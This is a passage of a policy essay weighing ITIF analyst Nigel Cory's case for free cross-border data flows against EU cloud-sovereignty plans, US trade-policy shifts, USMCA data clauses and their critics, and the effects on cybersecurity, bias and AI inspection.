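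American companies would lose less than Cory's description of the earlier framework suggests. The two lower levels stay open to the largest of them, and most public-sector demand is at those levels, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. Public buyers could also award at most 15 of 120 points for research and manufacturing in Europe. An American bidder with no European research could make up those points with a better or cheaper service.

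The act starts with public bodies, but McDermott expects that it could also affect private companies in highly critical sectors. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) points to an "open source first" principle for public purchases as a further difficulty for American software companies. That principle could also help China, because several of the best open AI models are Chinese and a European cloud company could run one on its own machines without sending data to Beijing.

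### Lost scale and Chinese competitors

Cory opposes such rules because, he argues, American companies need foreign sales to pay for research. The amount of research they would lose depends on the size of the market that closes. To use invented figures, if a company earns $100 in Europe, $20 of it from public bodies, and a quarter of that public business requires the top two levels, it loses $5 in sales. A rule for sensitive public contracts therefore threatens research budgets much less than one for banks, hospitals and factories would.

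Cory credits the technology sector with $672.9 billion, or 76 percent, of American research funding in 2022. That figure covers all American business, including drug companies and carmakers.

A European official could use the argument about scale to defend guaranteed public contracts for European cloud companies. If cloud services are expensive to build and cheap to extend, a European company can hardly start while American rivals already have the customers. Public contracts would give it some scale, but they work only if it eventually becomes good enough to compete without help. The OECD and WTO study can't settle whether it would. Its economists acknowledge that their model leaves out the economies of scale and network effects that some people use to defend industrial policy.

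Cory warns that Chinese companies will take the markets that American companies lose. He puts the Chinese companies' discounts at "50-80 percent of U.S. providers" and gives no source. If an American company charges $100 for a service, this could mean a Chinese price of $50 to $80, or one of $20 to $50.

The warning fits Southeast Asia better than the upper levels of Europe's proposal, where a Chinese company would fail a test of EU control just as an American one would. Cory reports that Southeast Asian governments often lack the means to compare cloud providers on anything but price. Chinese providers also welcome localization, which American companies oppose. Localization laws benefit companies that have already built local data centers, and Alibaba Cloud's general manager for India called that country's push for local storage "a big opportunity".

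Europe could still help Chinese companies indirectly if poorer countries copied its rules. An Indonesian government that wanted to use fewer American cloud services but had no large domestic provider might buy from Alibaba. Cory's argument that digital rules spread from country to country matters more here than the contracts at stake in Europe.

### American law and the risk of being cut off

European governments have their own reasons for wanting local control. Propp (2026), in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, quotes the argument that Europe can't risk depending on others for the technology that runs its hospitals and energy grids. A version of the article at the Cross-Border Data Forum describes the act as largely an attempt to "dethrone" American cloud companies in Europe, which is compatible with that argument.

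One concern is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities with a lawful request obtain data from an American company even if the company stores them abroad. Amazon and Microsoft sell "sovereign" cloud services in Europe, but the parent companies remain American. *Sovereign AI*, an article by the software company SoftwareSeni, reports that Microsoft acknowledged before the French Senate that it can't guarantee that EU data are safe from American requests.

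ITIF's reasoning supports this concern. In the 2021 report, Cory and Dascoli argued that localization is unnecessary because a company can't escape a country's laws by moving its data abroad. By the same logic, an American company can't escape American law by moving its data to Frankfurt. A European government that accepts this argument has a strong reason to care about who owns the server rather than where it is.

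Cory replies that governments should judge clouds on legal and technical criteria. In the title of a 2023 ITIF paper, he called on Europe to focus on "technology, not nationality". He wants the United States and its allies to draw up shared criteria for audits, responses to security incidents, data handling and openness about government requests for data. He thinks American companies would do well against these criteria. Courts review American requests for data and the large cloud companies publish reports on them, whereas China has no independent court that could stop its government. He complains that officials in many countries examine the CLOUD Act closely but pay much less attention to Chinese law.

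That is a good reason to treat American and Chinese providers differently. But it also makes nationality relevant again, since the legal test depends on the company's home country. Cory accepts this for China, where he says that "no amount of corporate compliance investment" can solve the problem. Europeans who apply the same kind of test to the United States may judge it less favorably than he does. EU courts have already struck down two agreements on data transfers to the United States. The American government also applies a nationality test to its own sensitive data. ITIF's list of localization measures includes GovCloud, an Amazon service for US agencies that only American citizens may administer.

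Cory's criteria are less useful against the risk that a foreign government cuts off the service. Mondaq reports that on June 12, 2026, nine days after the Commission published its proposal, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two of the American developer Anthropic's most capable models. Independent courts and careful audits wouldn't have preserved a European hospital's access to those models.

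Customers can reduce the risk without choosing a provider by nationality. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, a guide for buyers from the law firm Baker Donelson, suggests asking what happens to the service under sanctions or export controls, and whether the customer can retrieve its data in a usable format and move to another provider. This works for stored records if another provider has room for them, but it doesn't help a customer who has built a service on a model that only one American company can run.

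## Security, safety and large firms: the dispute over US trade rules

In late October 2023, the United States stopped backing the trade rules that Cory most wants. During talks among more than 90 countries on a digital trade agreement at the World Trade Organization (WTO), it withdrew its proposals to protect data flows, ban localization and stop governments from demanding source code, the text that programmers write to build software. The Office of the US Trade Representative wanted "enough policy space" for debates at home, according to Murphy (2023), who at the time ran international affairs at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

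The rest of the government didn't fully agree. The Cross-Border Data Forum noted that a National Security Council spokesman reaffirmed American support for trusted data flows. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* pointed out that the United States also joined a G7 statement in favor of free data flows three days after the withdrawal.

Trade Representative Katherine Tai defended the decision in December. She said it would be "massive malpractice" and probably "policy suicide" to get ahead of decisions the country still had to make about its own laws. Cory answered within a week, in ITIF's *USTR Tai’s Justification to Take a Time-out on Digital Trade* (2023). He wrote that the Biden administration had negotiated a data agreement with the EU without a national privacy law, so it could negotiate trade rules too. He added that the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement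 (USMCA) contained such rules and had not undermined California's privacy law, and that Australia, Japan and Singapore had signed several digital agreements and still passed new laws. Cory also accused Tai of helping progressive Democrats who had failed to get competition laws through Congress and now wanted foreign governments to be free to target American technology firms.

His examples work for ordinary privacy laws, but Tai's worry about timing soon proved reasonable for another kind of law. In April 2024, Congress barred data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) argues that this law would have violated the data-flow rule the United States proposed at the WTO in 2019. China took part in those talks, so Washington would have owed it the same open transfers that it owed its allies.

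### The reversal under Trump

Under Biden, the Trade Representative's office also wrote less about localization. It analyzed localization mandates in 24 countries in 2023 but only seven in 2024, according to the Hinrich Foundation. The Trump administration put localization back on its list of trade barriers and began to raise it in bilateral talks. Cory told Congress in January 2026 that Biden's policy had signaled to other governments that they could target American firms "without fear of reprisals", and that Trump had corrected this.

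The signal can't explain most of the growth Cory has documented, because his count of localization measures more than doubled between 2017 and 2021, when the United States still supported the rules. Rangel and colleagues don't find the count alarming. They compare his 144 measures with 769 potentially restrictive measures on iron and steel between 2009 and 2021, and note that steel exports still grew by $170 billion between 2017 and 2021. But export values also rise when steel gets more expensive, and a ban on data transfers can matter more than many minor rules.

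Trump's agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia require both countries to let data flow to the United States "across trusted borders". Rangel and colleagues point out that the United States made no matching promise. This resembles China's one-way approach to data, although the United States still restricts far less data than China does. Cory and Sinha concede that it is unclear whether anyone can enforce the agreements.

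On February 18, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable ordering American diplomats to oppose "data localization mandates" and track proposals to restrict data flows. Reuters revealed the cable a week later in a story that CP24 published as *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). The cable's argument, which is close to Cory's, is that such laws raise costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI and cloud services, and help governments censor. The cable also gave diplomats talking points for the privacy certification system that Cory wants to expand. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert, told Reuters that Washington was demanding that Europeans disregard their own privacy rules. If many Europeans agree with him, the pressure could increase demand for sovereign clouds, which it is meant to prevent.

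The reversal has not produced the WTO rules that Cory wants. In 2024, the countries leading the talks drafted a text without data-flow obligations. Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, reports that by October 2026, 67 WTO members backed an e-commerce agreement and Switzerland had begun consultations on joining it. But the Trump administration had joined India, Pakistan and Brazil in questioning the agreement's legal status, as Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported in July.

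### What the treaties forbid

The USMCA has the strictest data rules of the three agreements that Rangel and colleagues compare. Under Article 19.11, no member may "prohibit or restrict" cross-border transfers of information, including personal information, that a company makes for its business. Article 19.12 bars a member from requiring companies to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition for doing business there.

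| | USMCA (2019) | Mercosur (2021) | EU–New Zealand (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Do not restrict transfers | Allow transfers for business | Do not use listed forms of localization |
| Where the data may go | Any country | Any country | The other party |
| Local storage mandates | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Exception for transfer rules | Only if no stricter than necessary | No necessity test | Each party judges its own privacy rules |

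A government can depart from Article 19.11 for a legitimate public purpose if its rule does not discriminate arbitrarily, serve as disguised protectionism, or restrict transfers more than necessary. Article 19.12 has no such exception of its own.

Rangel and colleagues use an Australian law to show how the necessity test might work. The law lets copies of health records go only to countries with suitable protection. Another government could argue that Australia should instead trust companies with a privacy certificate. If the panel agreed, Australia would have to change the law or face tariffs. The certificate comes from the system that Cory promotes, so a challenger could use that system as evidence that a stricter national law is unnecessary.

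Rangel and colleagues report that governments failed in 46 of 48 attempts to use similar exceptions at the WTO. But governments tend to bring cases they expect to win, so this record is weak evidence about laws that nobody challenged.

Cory distinguishes duties that follow data wherever it goes from rules that tie data to a place. This distinction fits the EU–New Zealand text better than it fits the USMCA. The EU–New Zealand text bans local storage mandates and leaves privacy rules to each party. Cory would probably still object to that text, because its privacy exception would protect European transfer rules that he fears amount to de facto localization.

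National security creates a similar problem for both sides. The WTO's security exception covers war and other emergencies in international relations. Panels have read it narrowly and ruled against the United States twice in 2022. Rangel and colleagues therefore want each country to judge its own security needs, as many American trade agreements already allow. That would protect the US bulk data rule, but it could also protect Vietnam's localization law. Cory and Sinha criticize an Asian trade agreement, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, for essentially letting members decide when they may break its data rules.

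The USMCA's future is also uncertain. The United States declined to renew it on July 1, 2026, according to Brookings' *USMCA fails to renew—but it’s not over yet* (2026). Its rules still apply because the agreement stays in force until 2036, as Mendoza explained in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (2026).

### Do free data flows favor large firms?

Rangel and colleagues agree with Cory that the quality and quantity of training data largely determine what an AI model can do, but they conclude that this makes free data flows dangerous. Google, Facebook and Amazon already collect data from people across the world, and treaty rules that guarantee their right to move and store it anywhere would help them extend their existing dominance to AI. A startup would get the same right but would have much less data to move.

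Cory replies that restrictions hurt small firms most. If a storage and certification rule cost every foreign company $200,000 a year, a company with $1 million in local sales would spend 20 percent of that revenue on compliance, while one with $1 billion would spend 0.02 percent. The small company might leave the country, and the large one would then have less competition.

Both effects could occur at once, and neither Cory's testimony nor the critics' paper measures which is larger. A useful study would compare the market shares of large and small firms before and after a country changed its transfer rules. It would also separate local startups from foreign ones, because a local startup that already stores its data in the country may gain from a rule that drives a foreign competitor away.

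Cory's point is strongest against rules that impose the same costs on companies of every size. Governments can spare small firms by exempting small transfers, as China did in 2024. They could also let data move freely and require the largest platforms to share some of it with competitors. That would address the critics' concern more directly than local storage, since a platform that stores its data in Jakarta can still refuse to share it with Indonesian startups.

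ITIF (2024) argues that the benefits reach well beyond technology companies, and says that traditional industries receive over 75 percent of the value from internet data flows. Its examples include Unilever, Tesco, Boeing and the mining company Rio Tinto. These examples show that a mine or a supermarket needs data from abroad, but the companies are all large, so they don't support Cory's case about small firms.

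### Disputes and predictions

The critics' most serious warnings concern laws that limit the power of AI companies. Rangel and colleagues argue that companies could use a broad data-flow rule against three kinds of government action:

- **Data-sharing mandates.** EU law requires banks to share payment data with competing apps when a customer asks. A company could argue that such a duty is so burdensome that it restricts data flows.
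- **Orders to delete a model.** The US Federal Trade Commission can make a company delete a model that it trained on improperly obtained data, and in 2021 it did this to a photo-storage business. A foreign company could call such an order a restriction on the information it needs.
- **Privacy rulings.** Authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined the American facial recognition company Clearview and ordered it to delete unlawfully processed data. Clearview could call the orders illegal trade barriers.

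These are predictions, and Rangel and colleagues cite no case in which a government used a data-flow clause against any such measure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the EU's Data Act, which contains sharing mandates, restricts data flows, but the United States and the EU have no agreement under which to bring that complaint. Clearview has refused to comply on the grounds that it has no office or customers in the EU, without relying on a trade treaty. A company would also have to persuade its government to bring the case, because Article 19.11 binds governments and other governments enforce it.

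The case for using the treaty against data-sharing mandates is weak, since they make more data move. The treaty's wording applies more plausibly to deletion orders and privacy rulings, which can stop a foreign company from using data it has taken abroad. WTO judges have defined a "restriction" as anything with a limiting effect. Rangel and colleagues think that, under that definition, even a tax on the sale of personal data could be open to challenge, such as the 3.3 percent tax a Washington state legislator proposed in 2017.

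Cory's side has equally little evidence, since members of the trans-Pacific agreement had brought no case over Vietnam's data localization when Cory and Sinha wrote. So far, the data clauses have not overturned the laws that critics want to protect or the best-known law that Cory wants to end. They may still have led some governments to drop proposals early to avoid a dispute, but such cases are hard to count.

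Direct pressure from Washington has had clearer effects. Cory's list of the Trump administration's "major wins" includes action on an Indian competition bill and a Thai law on online platforms, Vietnam's removal of some advance rules from its digital law, and a Korean commitment not to introduce platform regulations. Canada and New Zealand also gave up taxes on digital services. Many of these measures would have fallen mainly on the largest technology firms. This is better evidence for the critics' charge than the Clearview example, although it concerns American trade policy in general rather than data-flow clauses. Cory regards such measures as discrimination against American companies, and some may be. But a law that covers only the largest platforms will mostly affect American companies even if its drafters never considered nationality.

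### Funding and employers

People on both sides have interests in the outcome. On Cory's side, they include his consultancy's clients and the sponsors of his 2021 report and of his essay with Sinha. Rangel and colleagues call ITIF "a Big Tech-funded think tank" but cite no funding records. Rangel and Wallach work for Rethink Trade, a program of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate monopolies. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, published their paper, though the paper doesn't represent its official view. Vipra is an AI policy researcher.

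Such ties are a reason to check what an author leaves out. Cory says little about how data flows might strengthen dominant firms, while Rangel and colleagues give little attention to what storage rules cost small exporters. But the ties don't make an argument wrong. They have no bearing on the wording of Article 19.11, and the 7 percent estimate in the 2021 report would be just as weak if a charity had paid for it.

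Support for free data flows also extends beyond industry. In February 2024, ITIF joined civil rights and civil liberties groups and open-internet advocates in a letter urging the Biden administration to support a free and open internet while allowing for privacy and equity policies, according to ITIF's *Publications*.

### Cybersecurity

Companies look for attacks by comparing activity across countries. If a criminal tries the same stolen passwords at a bank's branches in Jakarta and Tokyo, a security team with both sets of login records can quickly recognize the pattern. When data localization rules keep each country's records within its borders, two teams may each see only a few failed logins. Cory argues that localization therefore weakens the detection of threats and fraud, slows the response to attacks, and takes engineers away from other work.

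His main evidence is an analysis by Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo, who judged localization against ISO 27002, an international standard for managing information security. As Cory summarizes it, localization harms 13 of the standard's 14 controls, and localization in two or more countries clearly limits a company's ability to manage its security as a whole. This suggests that the problem is broad, but the count doesn't measure severity, because a control counts as harmed whether the damage is small or large. To learn whether localization makes data less safe overall, researchers would need to compare breaches, detection times or losses in similar companies with and without it.

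The standard also concerns how a company protects its data, while many governments worry about which foreign states can access it. Since 2015, the Pentagon has required cloud companies to keep defense data in the United States unless an official approves otherwise, and in 2023 federal agencies proposed a similar rule for the most sensitive civilian systems. These agencies evidently think controlling where data is stored can be worth some loss of efficiency. Their approval procedure also suggests a compromise: a government could keep sensitive records at home but let companies send login data and attack reports abroad.

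### Bias and AI safety

Cory's older claim that larger data sets help AI avoid bias also needs qualifying. A developer might train a system to read medical scans using 100,000 images, 10,000 of them from Indonesia. Adding 900,000 American images would make the data set ten times larger but cut the Indonesian share from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the system might get no better at diagnosing Indonesian patients. Adding 40,000 Indonesian images would probably help them more. Free data flows would let the developer obtain those images, but the developer would still have to look for them. Free flows also wouldn't correct errors in the records, such as diagnoses that doctors missed more often in poorer patients.

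In his main texts, Cory doesn't develop an argument that AI safety research, the work of finding and preventing dangerous behavior in AI systems, depends on free data flows. To make that argument, he would need an example of safety work that requires data from abroad. For instance, researchers in London might want conversations with Indonesian users to learn whether a chatbot gives more dangerous advice in Indonesian than in English. Cory would then have to show that transfer rules stop them, since the chatbot's company may refuse to share the conversations anyway. He would also have to explain why researchers in Jakarta couldn't run the test and send back only the results.

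Trade rules could also hinder safety work by limiting outside inspection. Cory counts demands for source code and algorithms among digital trade barriers. His concern is legitimate because a government could pass a company's secrets to a local competitor or use them to plan cyberattacks. But an inspector may need the same information to check how an AI system works.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA forbids governments to demand source code as a condition for selling software, but lets a regulator or court obtain it for a specific investigation. This exception helps after an accident or a complaint, but a law that required every developer to open its system to inspectors before selling it would be harder to defend under this exception. The article does not mention model weights, which determine much more of an AI system's behavior than its source code does, so a government that demanded access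 to them could not be sure whether it was breaking the treaty.

The ban on local storage rules creates a related difficulty. Sweden requires companies to keep a copy of their accounting data in the country but lets them send other copies abroad. Rangel and colleagues think most digital trade agreements would forbid even this. A government that wanted AI developers to keep a local copy of their training records for inspectors could face the same objection. Cory would answer that regulators can demand the records wherever a company stores them. This works if the company has an office or customers to lose in the country. Clearview says it has neither in the EU, and a storage rule would probably have worked no better against it than the fines did.
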